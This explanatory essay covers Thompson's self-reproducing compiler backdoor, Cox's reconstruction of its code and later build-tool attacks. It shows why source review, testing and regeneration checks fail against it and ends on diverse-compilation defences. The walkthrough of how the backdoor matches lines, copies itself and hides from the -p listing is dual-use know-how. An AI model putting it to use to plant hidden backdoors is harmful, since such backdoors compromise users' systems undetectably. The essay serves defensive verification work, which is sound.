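# Compiler backdoors that survive source review, and how an independent check can be regained

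## What a compiler is, and where the compiler itself comes from

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into an executable, the machine code that a processor runs. Security auditors mostly read source code because it is far easier to review than machine code. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation on attacks through compilers, points out that this practice assumes the source accurately represents what the computer will run. If the translation goes wrong, by accident or by design, an auditor can read every line of the source and find no fault, yet the executable may do something the source does not show.

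The compiler is a program too, and an earlier compiler turned its source code into the executable on the auditor's machine. So even after reading that source, the auditor can't be sure that the earlier compiler translated it faithfully.

### From source code to executable

Wheeler defines an executable as data that a computing environment, real or simulated, can run directly. Most programmers call it a binary, but Wheeler avoids that word because all data in a modern computer is binary.

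Compilers seldom produce a finished program on their own. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a widely used free compiler, translates source code into assembly language, a notation very close to the processor's own instructions, and then runs a separate program, the assembler, to turn that into machine code. A linker joins the resulting pieces and adds libraries, which hold ready-made code for common jobs such as printing. The compiler, assembler, linker, libraries and any other programs used in a build make up the toolchain. Any of them can alter the result, and so can the operating system they run on, so auditing only the compiler leaves the rest unchecked.

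An auditor wants the compiler to produce an executable that corresponds to its source code. In Wheeler's definition, an executable corresponds to its source code if and only if it always behaves as the source specifies, given that the environment running it behaves correctly. Correspondence concerns only the translation, so if the source contains an instruction to delete the user's files, an executable that deletes them still corresponds to it.

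Correspondence is hard to test directly because it covers everything a program might ever do. Whether comparing two executables is easier depends on the comparison. Whether two different executables always behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every pair. Wheeler gives a short argument for this, taken from Fred Cohen's early work on computer viruses. If such a procedure existed, someone could write two programs that each run it on the pair, behave differently if the answer is "alike", and behave the same if the answer is "different", so either answer would be wrong.

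Two executables are bit-for-bit identical if every bit is the same, which a short program can check by reading both files from start to end and stopping at the first difference. Identical executables behave identically in the same environment, but files that differ can also behave identically. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), an article by one of the developers of the Go programming language, includes a run of a 1970s Unix compiler that produced two executables of 12,918 bytes each. They differed in six bytes, only because the compiler had copied the name of the source file into its output. Bit-for-bit identity is therefore a stricter requirement than identical behavior, but anyone can check it.

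### Compilers have parents

Many compilers are self-hosting, meaning they are written in the language they compile. A C compiler written in C, for example, can compile itself. Developers have to write an early version of the first such compiler for a new language in some other language. After that, each version can build the next. The compiler used to build another compiler is its parent compiler, which is often an older release of the same compiler.

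Go 1.4, for example, has a compiler written in C. It compiles Go 1.5, which compiles Go 1.6, and so on. The Go developers never require a release to compile itself, and anyone can start from Go 1.4 and reproduce the current executables. But building Go 1.4 requires a C compiler, which was itself built by an earlier compiler.

Other suppliers compile each new version twice, first with the old compiler and then with the result. A new version often contains better optimisations, which make compiled programs run faster, and the second pass applies them to the compiler itself. The parent and child compilers then come from exactly the same source code, which Wheeler calls self-parenting. Two compilers can also build each other, as in Wheeler's example of a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

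### A number that is no longer in the source

A child compiler's behavior can depend on the parent that compiled it, as well as on its own source code, even after the parent has finished running. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the published version of his Turing Award lecture. His example is a small detail of C that most programmers never think about.

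C programmers write a line break inside a piece of text as two characters, a backslash and the letter n. In the computer's memory a line break is a single character, number 10 in ASCII, the standard table that assigns a number to each character. The compiler has to replace the two characters with the one number. The part that does so can look like this, in the form that *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* gives it (with the closing brackets added):

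```
c = next();
if (c == '\\') {
    c = next();
    if (c == 'n')
        c = '\n';
}
```

The code takes the next character of the text. If it is a backslash, which C writes as a double backslash, the code takes another character, and if that one is an n, it sets the result to `'\n'`. The number 10 appears nowhere in the code. As a definition, the last line is circular, since it defines a newline as a newline. Yet the compiler built from this source does put a 10 in the right place.

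The order of the programmers' steps explains this. The example below follows one line of the compiler's source through four attempts to compile it, starting with an old compiler that has no rule for `\n`.

| Line in the compiler's source | Compiler that translates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `c = '\n'` | The old compiler | An error: the old compiler has no rule for `\n` |
| `c = 10` | The old compiler | Compiler A, whose executable contains the number 10 |
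| `c = '\n'` | Compiler A | Compiler B, whose executable contains the number 10 |
| `c = '\n'` | Compiler B | Compiler C, whose executable contains the number 10 |

Compiler A replaces the `'\n'` in the revised source with 10, as it would any other `'\n'`. Compiler B therefore contains the number, and it passes the number to compiler C in the same way. The programmers can now throw away the source that contained the 10. Every later compiler in the line will still have the number, even though it appears nowhere in the current source.

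Thompson shows the newline code only in its finished, circular form, and works through the intermediate step with the vertical tab, which C writes as `\v`. He finds in an ASCII chart that the vertical tab is number 11, types 11 into the source, compiles it, and installs the result as the official C compiler. Then he changes the 11 to `'\v'`. He says that he has to "train" the compiler, and that this is as close to a learning program as he has seen. Removing the number also makes the source portable, because on a machine with a different character set the same source gives that machine's own code for the character, whereas a literal 11 would be wrong.

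*Whence '\n'?* traces a more recent case through a longer line of compilers. It starts from `just`, a small command-line tool written in Rust that handles `\n` with a line of code containing `'\n'`, and looks for where the character's number comes from. The Rust compiler, also written in Rust, handles `'\n'` with another line that contains `'\n'`. The first Rust compiler was written in an older language, OCaml, whose compiler took the value from `'\010'`, OCaml's notation for the character with decimal number 10. *Whence '\n'?* counts at least 81 handovers from one Rust compiler to the next between versions 1.0 and 1.81.0, with probably many more before that.

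No one in these examples meant any harm, and anyone with an ASCII chart could restore the missing number. But the examples matter for audits because they show that a compiler's source code does not completely describe the compiler. The rest of the description is in the parent compiler's executable, and it can stay there long after the text it came from is gone.

Compilers would pass on a mistake in the same way. Suppose the programmer had misread the chart and typed 12, the number of a different control character, for the vertical tab. In the next revision the line would read `c = '\v'`, which is correct, but every compiler from then on would produce 12. A reviewer would find no error in the current source, because it contains none. A wrong newline would show up on the screen within minutes, but hardly anyone uses the vertical tab, so this mistake might last for years. Thompson's lecture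 goes on to replace the wrong number with a deliberate backdoor.

### Trusted, trustworthy and checked

Everyone who builds software with such a compiler trusts it in the sense that they rely on it, whatever their opinion of it. *Trustyworthy Computing* gives the US Department of Defense's definitions, under which a trusted component "can break the security policy" and a trustworthy one, which is worth relying on, "will not fail". A carefully built program that nobody uses for anything important is trustworthy but not trusted. The dangerous combination is a component that is trusted but not trustworthy. Wheeler's example is an attacker who develops a useful program, attracts users, and later hides an attack in it, which makes him "a trusted (but not trustworthy) supplier".

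Governments have used formal evaluation to try to ensure that the systems people rely on for critical work are trustworthy. *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008) describes the best-known attempt, the American "Orange Book" (officially the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria), and the Common Criteria that replaced it.

Specialists use "trusted" and "untrusted" in more than one sense. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives two meanings for "untrusted process". The first is a component that cannot affect the security of the system whatever it does, for instance because the operating system confines it. The second is a component that nobody has evaluated, so one must assume it may contain hostile code. A compiler that nobody has examined is untrusted in the second sense but trusted in the first, because its output runs with whatever powers the finished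 program has. In diverse double-compiling, Wheeler's remedy, "trusted compiler" has a narrower technical meaning. It means there is justified confidence that nothing in the compiler will affect the result of that one test.

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* dismisses the complaint that people should trust less as a waste of time, since nobody in a modern society grows all their own food or builds their own shelter from their own materials. Wheeler thinks the serious problem begins when people cannot independently verify what they trust, and that compilers had put users in this position because no practical process existed for confirming that an executable matched its source. This seems right, and it makes the independence of the check the central issue.

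An independent check is one whose result cannot be determined by a fault in the thing being checked. Suppose a programmer tests the compiler that has the mistyped vertical tab by comparing the character that `"\v"` produces in a piece of text with `'\v'`. The faulty compiler translates both as 12, and the test passes. It would pass with any other number too, so it cannot show whether 12 is right. If the programmer instead compares the character with 11, copied from the ASCII chart, the test fails and exposes the mistake. This second check is independent because no compiler had any part in producing the chart.

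The suspect compiler also translates the second test. A typing error made years ago cannot interfere with that translation, but someone who altered the compiler on purpose could make it recognise the test and let it pass. The programmer might then inspect the bytes of the executable directly instead. But she needs another program to display them, and some compiler built that program, quite possibly the suspect one. The same is true of the program that compares two files bit by bit, and of the operating system that supplies the files.

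Once every tool at hand descends from a suspect one, from where can anyone check it?

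## How a compiler backdoor hides and copies itself

Ten years before Thompson's lecture appeared in print, two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described a backdoor that a compiler passes on to its successors. Their *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974) examined the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. The Air Force had asked Honeywell, the manufacturer, to make Multics more secure. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell replied that it was already secure enough, and that the Air Force commissioned the study to show otherwise.

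The two officers planted backdoors, which they called trap doors, to see whether anyone would notice. They put one into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to a computer at the Pentagon. It was harmless as installed, but changing one instruction would have armed it. The published report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an odd error message exposed it during an audit at General Motors, another Multics customer.

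Trap doors of this kind were patches to executables, so reading the source code could not reveal them, but recompiling the system from clean source would remove them. The report suggested that customers recompile, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code for that purpose. Karger and Schell then pointed out how an attacker could get around this remedy.

Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it detected when it was compiling part of the core, added a trap door to the output, and left the addition out of the listing printed for the programmer. The altered compiler could also insert the alteration when it compiled itself, so recompiling the compiler would not remove it. An attacker could use an assembler equally well. Karger and Schell thought this much more complex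 than their other trap doors, because it required detailed knowledge of the compiler's design. They still estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as attacks they had priced at under $4,000, or less than $20,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times their figures nominal.

Thompson read about the idea there and built it. By the time he gave his lecture in October 1983, he could no longer find the reference, and in the printed version he credited an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell sent him a copy, and he corrected the citation in a later reprint.

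### A program that prints itself

Copying is the difficult part. When a backdoored compiler translates clean compiler source code, that source contains no backdoor to copy. The compiler has to carry the backdoor's text inside itself and write it out in full, including the part that does the writing. This looks impossible at first, because a text that contains a copy of itself would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on without end.

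Thompson and his college friends used to solve this puzzle for fun, competing to write the shortest program that printed its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* gives this one in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part between the quotation marks is a string, text that the program stores as data under the name `s`. It is a template for the whole program, with the placeholder `%r` marking one gap. The instruction `print(s%s)` fills the gap with `s` itself and prints the result. `%r` also puts quotation marks around whatever fills the gap, and the doubled `%%` comes out as a single `%`. The output therefore consists of `s=`, the template in quotation marks, and `;print(s%s)`, which together reproduce the program character for character. The program avoids the endless regress by using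 one string twice, as the template and as the filling.

Thompson needed two properties of such programs for his attack. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of "excess baggage" that gets copied along with the rest. In Python, for example, everything after a `#` is a comment that has no effect, and this longer program also prints itself exactly:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s) # any text';print(s%s) # any text
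```

In a compiler, the baggage can be a backdoor.

### Two changes to the compiler

Thompson first changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks a user's password, the resulting program accepted either the correct password or one he had chosen. He could then log in as anyone. But anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would see the change, and if Thompson deleted it, the next compiler built from that source would be clean.

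The second change solved this problem. When the altered compiler compiled its own source code, it added both changes to the output, using the technique of the self-printing program. Thompson then followed the same steps as with the vertical tab, writing both changes into the compiler's source, compiling it with the ordinary compiler, installing the result as the official compiler, and deleting the changes from the source. After that, compiling the clean source with the official compiler produced another backdoored compiler every time.

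### The code itself

The lecture contains only simplified sketches. The working code became public forty years later, after Thompson remarked at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had asked him for it. Russ Cox, the Go developer who wrote *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, asked that September and received a file called `nih.a`, short for "not invented here". Another copy was already online, unnoticed, among old Unix tapes that a historical archive had posted two months earlier. Cox concludes from the dates in the file and the version of Unix it needs that Thompson wrote the code between June 1974 and June 1975.

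The attack takes 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It acts as the compiler reads its input, before translation begins. After reading each line of a source file, the altered compiler calls a function named `codenih`, which compares the line with a few fixed pieces of text. If the line matches, the function adds more code to the end of it in memory, leaving the file on disk unchanged.

| Text that `codenih` matches | Program it belongs to | What happens |
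|---|---|---|
| `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` | `login` | The function adds code that accepts the password "codenih" |
| `av[4] = "-P";` | The compiler | The function adds nothing, but sets a counter to 1 |
| `while(getline()) {` | The compiler | If the counter is at 1, the function adds a call to `codenih` and sets the counter to 2 |
| `fflush(obuf);` | The compiler | If the counter is at 2, the function adds a call to a second function, `repronih`, and sets the counter to 3 |

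The counter keeps the function from changing other programs by accident. Many programs might contain `while(getline()) {`, and adding a call to `codenih` to one of them would make it fail to compile. The line with `av[4]` is unusual enough to identify the compiler, so the function changes the more common lines only after it has found that one.

The two added calls need functions that the clean source doesn't contain. At the end of every file, the altered compiler runs `repronih`, which stops at once unless the counter has reached 3. A count of 3 means the file was the compiler's own source, so `repronih` adds the complete text of both functions to the end. It stores that text as a list of numbers, one for each character. As in the Python trick, it writes ordinary text up to a placeholder, then the whole list as numbers, then the ordinary text that follows the placeholder. The placeholder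 is a per cent sign. Wherever else the code needs one, it uses the character's number instead, so the sign itself occurs only once.

For `login`, the added code compares what the user typed with "codenih". If they match, it skips to the end of both the encrypted password and the stored one, so the check that follows passes.

The line at the top of `codenih` makes it do nothing when the compiler runs with `-p`, an option in the old C compiler that printed the source text after this first stage of processing. Without that check, a programmer who used `-p` would have seen the added code. Karger and Schell had similarly proposed keeping the trap door out of the compiler's listing.

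Cox ran all this in a simulator of 1970s Unix. He first prepared the altered source, which swelled from 12,902 characters to 20,501, so nobody reading it could have missed the change. Then he compared the executables:

| Source code compiled | Compiler that translated it | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The existing clean compiler | 10,724 bytes |
| With Thompson's additions | The existing clean compiler | 12,918 bytes |
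| Original | The new clean compiler | 10,724 bytes |
| Original | The backdoored compiler | 12,918 bytes |

In the last row, the clean source produced a compiler 2,194 bytes larger than it should have been. After one more round, which removed the difference in file names, the backdoored compiler reproduced itself bit for bit from clean source, so a regeneration check would have passed. Cox then installed it, rebuilt the compiler and `login` from their original sources, and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

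Cox was surprised by how short the backdoor code was. He had expected complicated pattern matching deep inside the compiler, but the code simply replaces text. This suggests that Karger and Schell overestimated the difficulty, at least for someone who knows the compiler as well as Thompson did. Wheeler also thinks that one knowledgeable person could write such an attack, and that getting permission to replace the compiler's executable is usually harder. Cox needed the administrator's password to install the backdoor.

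He also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler. It intercepts the source text in the same way, and changes a program that should print "hello, world" so that it prints "backdoored!". After he removed his changes from the source and used the altered compiler to rebuild from the clean source, the new compiler still altered the program's output.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the attack on his colleagues at PWB (Programmer's Workbench), a Bell Labs group that maintained its own version of Unix. At the 2023 conference he said he had "got somebody to steal it from me" and had then watched to see whether they found the backdoor. The theft seems less arranged in the account of Douglas McIlroy, also of Bell Labs, who recalled that a vigilant person at PWB had noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and grabbed it. According to Cox, who compared many accounts,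 PWB's `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor as well.

Thompson (2021) wrote in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a thread on a mailing list about Unix history, that a bug of his in the self-copying code made the compiler one byte larger each time PWB recompiled it. The programmers there experimented with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself, which left them with a clean compiler. Thompson wasn't sure they ever realised what had happened. Cox points out that executables on that system always had an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes at every second compilation instead. Thompson did not keep the faulty version, and the surviving code doesn't have the bug.

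Other people who were there remember PWB understanding more. In the same thread, McIlroy (2021) thought it impressive that they "found the horse even though they weren't looking for it", and Linderman (2021) recalls that the programmer Larry Wehr ran `nm`, a tool that lists the names of the functions in an executable, and found one that appeared nowhere in the source. If that is right, PWB had direct evidence that its compiler did not match its source code, whether or not anyone suspected a deliberate attack. These are memories of events about 45 years old, and I don't expect the thread to settle the matter.

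Wheeler now writes on his web page that he has no evidence that anyone recognised the backdoor as an attack, but that the bug did make the attack fail. This corrects his dissertation, which says that "the attack was never detected", and differs from older accounts, which often say that nobody noticed anything. Wheeler adds that it would be unwise to expect future attackers to make such a mistake, since they need only check that the compiler produces the same bytes each time.

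Wheeler also writes in his dissertation that Thompson's demonstration subverted the disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable assembly language, and in another place that it subverted the symbolic debugger, which programmers use to inspect a running program. Either change would have hidden the backdoor from someone who examined the executable directly. Wheeler gives no source, though he thanks Thompson for comments on his work and may have heard it from him. But Thompson mentions only `login` and the compiler in his lecture, and the surviving code changes nothing else. Its only concealment from inspection is the `-p` test. Linderman's story also counts slightly against the claim, because `nm` gave accurate output, though `nm` is neither a disassembler nor a debugger. The version that PWB took is lost, so nobody can rule out that it did more.

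The compiler also builds the disassembler, so an attacker could add a third change that makes the disassembler skip the backdoor. According to lecture notes from NYU, whether disassembly would expose the attack depends on whether the disassembler was also bugged.

The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, includes a rumour that the altered `login` reached the company BBN, where someone used it at least once to log in as "kt". Thompson told Cox that it could not have reached BBN. The code doesn't fit the story either, because "codenih" works only as a password for an existing account.

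### Why the attack is fragile

Wheeler's analysis separates the attack into triggers and payloads. A trigger is a condition that sets off a malicious event, such as the compiler compiling the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`. A payload is the code that does the damage, together with the code that inserts it. A useful attack needs at least two triggers, one for a target the attacker cares about and one for the compiler itself. It also depends on non-discovery, meaning that the victims don't detect it before, during or after the event. Even temporary secrecy may be enough, since the attacker can use the time to break into other systems. The longer the attack stays hidden, the harder it is to work out who was responsible.

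If a trigger fires when it shouldn't, the strange result may expose the attack. If it fails to fire, the attacker loses that target, and if every trigger aimed at the compiler fails during a single rebuild, the backdoor disappears from all later versions. Wheeler calls this susceptibility to failure "fragility".

Small changes to the source code could disable Thompson's backdoor. Its matching function skips tabs at the start of a line but otherwise requires an exact match, so a programmer who typed a second space before `crypt` would have disabled the `login` trigger without knowing that it existed. Renaming the variable `av` in the compiler would have stopped the backdoor from copying itself. The attack also doesn't work on the June 1974 version of Unix, the one just before the version it was made for. There, the first stage of compilation processed only files that began with the character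 `#`, and the compiler's own source file did not, so the altered compiler would never have examined it.

Wheeler thinks defenders mostly can't count on ordinary maintenance to eventually remove such a backdoor. An attacker can include many narrow triggers, aimed at different parts of the compiler and at different targets, such as the login system and the networking code. If some fail, another may still let the attacker back in to install new ones. A malfunctioning payload may look like an ordinary compiler defect, which programmers often work around without investigating.

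The triggers can also be outside the compiler. Wheeler mentions the assembler, the loader that puts programs into memory, the operating system and the libraries. Thompson thought a backdoor would be harder to find at lower levels, and that a well-installed one in the processor's microcode (the instructions built into the hardware) would be "almost impossible to detect". Karger and Schell had suggested putting one in the code that starts up the system, because few people understand it.

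Each additional trigger, though, makes the altered executable differ more from the unaltered one, and each additional compiler that an attacker corrupts is another chance of discovery. Wheeler therefore expects attackers to concentrate on compilers that many people use or that build something valuable. Both of the planted backdoors whose fate is known, the one in Multics and the one at PWB, were discovered because their makers made errors, not because anyone was searching for them. These discoveries are a poor basis for confidence, since a backdoor without such errors would have remained unknown.

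### Tampering outside the laboratory

Criminals have tampered with compilers and the tools around them. The case closest to Thompson's is Win32.Induc, a virus discovered in 2009 that attacked installations of the compiler for Delphi, a programming language for Windows. Once it had altered an installation, every program compiled there carried the virus. Both copy themselves through a compiler, but Thompson's backdoor passes from one version of the compiler to the next, while Induc passed from a compiler into ordinary programs, and from those programs to other people's Delphi installations. Wheeler describes the virus only briefly and doesn't say who found it or how many machines it reached.

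XcodeGhost, in 2015, affected far more familiar software. Attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's package of tools for writing iPhone and Mac programs. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built. FireEye, one of several security firms that reported it, estimated that it had infected more than 4,000 apps, including Angry Birds 2 and the messaging app WeChat. The apps' own source code was clean, so reviewing it would not have helped. But XcodeGhost spread because developers installed the counterfeit, and nothing in Wheeler's account suggests that it copied itself into other compilers.

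Wheeler's page lists two later cases. In Operation ShadowHammer, which Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming tools of at least three games companies, so that Microsoft's Visual Studio used a malicious library instead of a genuine one with a similar name. Octopus Scanner, which Alvaro Muñoz described in 2020, inserted backdoors into projects made with the NetBeans programming tool and spread through the files those projects produced. It copied itself through the build process, as Induc did, but did not pass itself from one version of a compiler to the next. The attack on the software company SolarWinds also altered a product during its build, without a self-copying compiler.

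Thompson, Cox and others have built full trusting-trust attacks as demonstrations. Manish Goregaokar built one for the Rust compiler, and Niklas Rosencrantz built one, with the hypothetical aim of stealing Bitcoin, for a 2023 master's thesis. Wheeler's page cites work as recent as January 2026, but none of the attacks by criminals or spies that it lists is a confirmed full trusting-trust attack. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful one would be designed to leave nothing to find. Cox's explanation, that attackers don't need anything so elaborate, also seems plausible. Hardly anyone checks whether the executables they run match the published source, and many programmers download and run strangers' code without reading it.

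One story on Wheeler's page, if true, describes a full attack. Programmer Mike Stute recalled spending 15 days trying to remove unwanted messages from a program before finding that the compiler was putting them back. A former graduate student had altered the compiler, which also added a secret password to the login program. Stute says he and his colleagues recompiled the compiler from its source code and thought they had solved the problem, but the new compiler did the same thing. Nobody appears to have confirmed the account independently.

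## Why checks made with the corrupted tools fail

If the story is accurate, Stute and his colleagues did what most programmers would do and recompiled the compiler from its source code, expecting the trouble to stop. Recompiling works against an executable that someone has merely tampered with, but not against a compiler that copies its own backdoor. Most other careful checks made with the programs already on the machine also fail against such a compiler.

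### The obvious checks

Reading the compiler's source fails because the backdoor isn't in it. Thompson warned that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code. The attacker must have written the backdoor as source code at some point, but a reviewer who checks older versions can still miss it. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker adds the self-copying code to the second of three releases and removes it from the third. Anyone who reads only the first and third finds clean code in both, but the third compiler carries the backdoor if the second compiler built it. To catch this, the reviewer has to read every change in every release, and even that fails if the attacker compiled the altered source privately and never put it into a release.

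Programs that scan source code for flaws don't help either. They mostly look for common mistakes by honest programmers, and an attacker can revise his code until the same scanner reports nothing.

Testing can easily miss a compiler backdoor. Goerigk and Langmaack (2001) point out in *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?*, a University of Kiel report on proving compilers correct, that a corrupted compiler needs to mistranslate only two programs, its own source and a target such as `login`. To expose the backdoor, a test suite would have to include one of these two out of an unlimited number of possible programs.

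The tester would also have to notice that the result was wrong. If she compiles `login` and tries a few correct and incorrect passwords, it accepts and rejects them as it should. The backdoor password, "codenih", is one of about eight billion seven-letter combinations in lower case, and trying them all at one per second would take some 250 years. Random testing of the compiler does no better. Wheeler mentions Faigon's method, which generates many random programs, compiles each with the suspect compiler and a reference compiler, and looks for differences when the programs run. This finds ordinary compiler defects, but a random program is extremely unlikely to contain the line `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, and without that line the `login` backdoor does nothing.

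A more determined auditor might disassemble the executable. If the suspect compiler built the disassembler, an attacker can make the disassembler omit the backdoor from its listing. A disassembler from elsewhere avoids this, but the auditor must then check the machine code of an entire compiler. Goerigk and Langmaack's compiler turns a tiny Lisp function that multiplies two numbers and adds three into 74 bytes of machine code for the Transputer, a 1980s processor. They say that nobody could conscientiously check even those bytes directly against the source.

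Their solution was a compiler that works in four stages and writes out the program after each one. Every stage makes small, local changes and no optimisations, so a person can compare successive versions and check each line against a written rule. A prior proof shows that the rules preserve the program's meaning, so the person checking doesn't need to understand the code. Goerigk and Langmaack insist that people do this by hand for the first trustworthy compiler, because a checking program would itself need a compiler, which would make the argument circular. The check is independent, but it takes a great deal of work, and Wheeler thinks it too laborious for industrial compilers, which are huge and optimise heavily.

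Watching programs as they run reveals little, because a corrupted compiler reads source code and writes an executable, like any other compiler. A backdoored `login` also behaves normally until someone types the hidden password. In theory, a monitor could continuously compare a running program with its source code. Wheeler objects that this would slow everything down and that, given how much modern compilers rearrange code, the monitor would be far more complex than a compiler. The monitor would also need compiling, and a corrupted compiler could compromise it. Simpler tools such as Tripwire, which report changes to important files, help only if the files were clean when first recorded.

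Wheeler says that switching to an interpreted language "simply moves the attack location". An interpreter carries out a program's source code directly, so the program has no separate executable in which a backdoor could hide, but the interpreter itself does. The usual Python interpreter is a C program, and a corrupted C compiler could add code to it that changes how it runs one particular Python program.

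### One equation with many solutions

Recompiling the compiler seems stronger than these checks because it ends in an exact comparison. Write c(s, x) for the executable that results when the compiler executable x translates the source code s. If a supplier built a compiler by compiling its source with itself, the executable should satisfy

c(s, x) = x

Wheeler calls this a regeneration check, and anyone with the source and the executable can do it. If the supplier used a different parent compiler, the auditor repeats the claimed build with that parent and compares the result with x.

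The equation can have more than one solution. For example, x² = x is true of both 0 and 1, so someone who knows only that a number satisfies it cannot tell whether the number is 0 or 1.

The mistyped vertical tab shows how this happens in a compiler. The source doesn't specify the character's number, so each compiler takes it from its parent compiler. A compiler whose executable contains the correct 11 reproduces itself exactly from this source, and so does one that contains the mistaken 12 or any other number that fits. Each of these compilers is a solution to the equation.

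Thompson's backdoor also comes from the parent compiler rather than the source. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* records a run in which the backdoored compiler reproduced itself exactly from clean source. The clean compiler also regenerated itself from that source. Cox shows only that the sizes match in that case, but he used the same source file under the same name both times, so there is no obvious reason for the bytes to differ. If x is the clean executable, y is the backdoored one, and c(s, x) is the result of compiling the clean source s with x, then c(s, x) = x and c(s, y) = y. An auditor whose compiler reproduces itself from s therefore can't tell whether it is x, y or another solution, such as a compiler whose backdoor uses a different password.

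Repeating the check doesn't help, because each repetition starts from the same executable. Asking other people to repeat it doesn't help either if they downloaded the same compiler. A thousand users could recompile the source and get identical files that all contain the backdoor.

In a 1982 note reposted in *Trojan horses* (Rees, 1985), Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, described how Thompson's experiment at Bell Labs ended. He wrote that the backdoor lasted several months on the other group's system, until someone copied the executable of the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that contained the backdoor, from another machine. Thompson instead recalled that the programmers broke the self-copying code while experimenting. Ritchie was writing less than ten years after the event and Thompson more than forty, which is some reason to prefer Ritchie's version. Neither attributes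 the backdoor's removal to recompiling from clean source alone.

### The compiler bootstrap test

Compiler developers often run a longer version of the regeneration check, which Niklaus Wirth described in a textbook. GCC's developers use it routinely. It starts with some other compiler, b, and builds three executables from the new compiler's source:

m0 = c(s, b)

m1 = c(s, m0)

m2 = c(s, m1)

The test passes if m1 = m2. The first executable, m0, comes from a different compiler, so its machine code may differ greatly from m1's even if both do the same job. But m0 and m1 both follow the instructions in s, so their outputs, m1 and m2, should be identical when they translate the same source.

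The test is based on a theorem. If s is correct and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), b is correct, every compilation finishes and the hardware works, then m1 = m2. The theorem doesn't prove the converse, that identical files mean the compiler is correct, which is what someone running the test wants to establish.

The step fails, for example, if the source mistranslates a language feature that the compiler itself never uses, because m1 and m2 will then be identical but both faulty. Goerigk used ACL2, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that a compiler executable can be corrupt even if its source is verified and it passes the bootstrap test. If b contains a backdoor of Thompson's kind, it inserts the backdoor into m0, m0 inserts it into m1, and m1 inserts it into m2. Even if the developers then delete b, the backdoor remains, and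 nothing they still have will reveal it.

Goerigk and Langmaack suggest comparing the new executable with an expected result that someone has verified separately, much as a programmer can check the value of a vertical tab against an ASCII chart. That would work, but in 2001 they doubted that anyone had ever verified a compiler executable this way.

In general, agreement among tools with a common ancestor is evidence only against faults that would not be passed down from it. All three executables in the bootstrap test descend from b. If a fault in b affects m1 and m2 differently, comparing them will expose it. If each compiler reproduces the fault in the next in the same form, the result is the same as if there were no fault.

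Many faults do fail to reproduce themselves, so the checks are still useful:

| Fault in the compiler's executable | Does regeneration expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chance memory error while the supplier was building it | Yes | The error doesn't recur in the new build |
| Malicious code that does not copy itself | Yes | Compiling the clean source leaves the code out |
| The buggy backdoor at PWB | Yes | The compiler grew as it recompiled itself |
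| A mistyped vertical tab that survives only in the executable | No | Each compiler passes the wrong number to the next |
| Thompson's finished backdoor | No | Each compiler passes on an exact copy |

A failed check is more often a sign of poor record-keeping than of an attack. Wheeler found that compilers frequently fail to regenerate because their suppliers didn't record the exact settings and tools they had used. Some compilers are also nondeterministic, for example because they read uninitialized memory. Wheeler compares the regeneration check to the control in an experiment. It shows whether the auditor controls the build conditions, and unless she does, a more demanding comparison means little. Even without a comparison, recompiling the next release often removes malicious code that can't copy itself.

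### Comparing two unrelated compilers

The rule about descent suggests using a compiler from a different line. The simplest test is to compile the source with both compilers and compare the executables. But two good compilers will almost certainly produce different executables, even from a program that only prints the sum of 2 and 2. Comparing the bytes is therefore useless at this point, and the auditor has to find out whether the two executables always behave alike.

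No procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent. In Fred Cohen's proof, two programs run the supposed procedure on themselves and then behave contrary to its answer. They need the full text of both programs to do this, which they can produce with the self-printing technique that Thompson used in his backdoor. *Cure of Computer Viruses* applies the argument to viruses that change as they spread, showing that no general procedure can determine whether two variants of a virus are equivalent.

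The proof still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and there has been some research on comparing executables in this way. Wheeler considers it very difficult in practice. It is also a poor defence against an attacker, who can arrange for his executable to be one of the difficult cases. If the checker often answers "don't know" about uncorrupted compilers, that answer won't make anyone suspicious. The auditor could instead run both compilers on many inputs and compare what they do, but that is testing again, which can easily miss a backdoor that acts on only two programs.

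### Compiling through a disguise

Three months after Thompson's lecture appeared in print, the same journal published a letter by S. Draper that proposed a different use for a second compiler. Draper suggested writing a "paraphrase" of the compiler that does the same job with different text, perhaps with a few dummy statements. The suspect compiler compiles the paraphrase, and the compiled paraphrase then compiles the official source. A backdoor that copies itself only when it finds the official compiler's text would not copy itself into the compiled paraphrase, so it would be lost.

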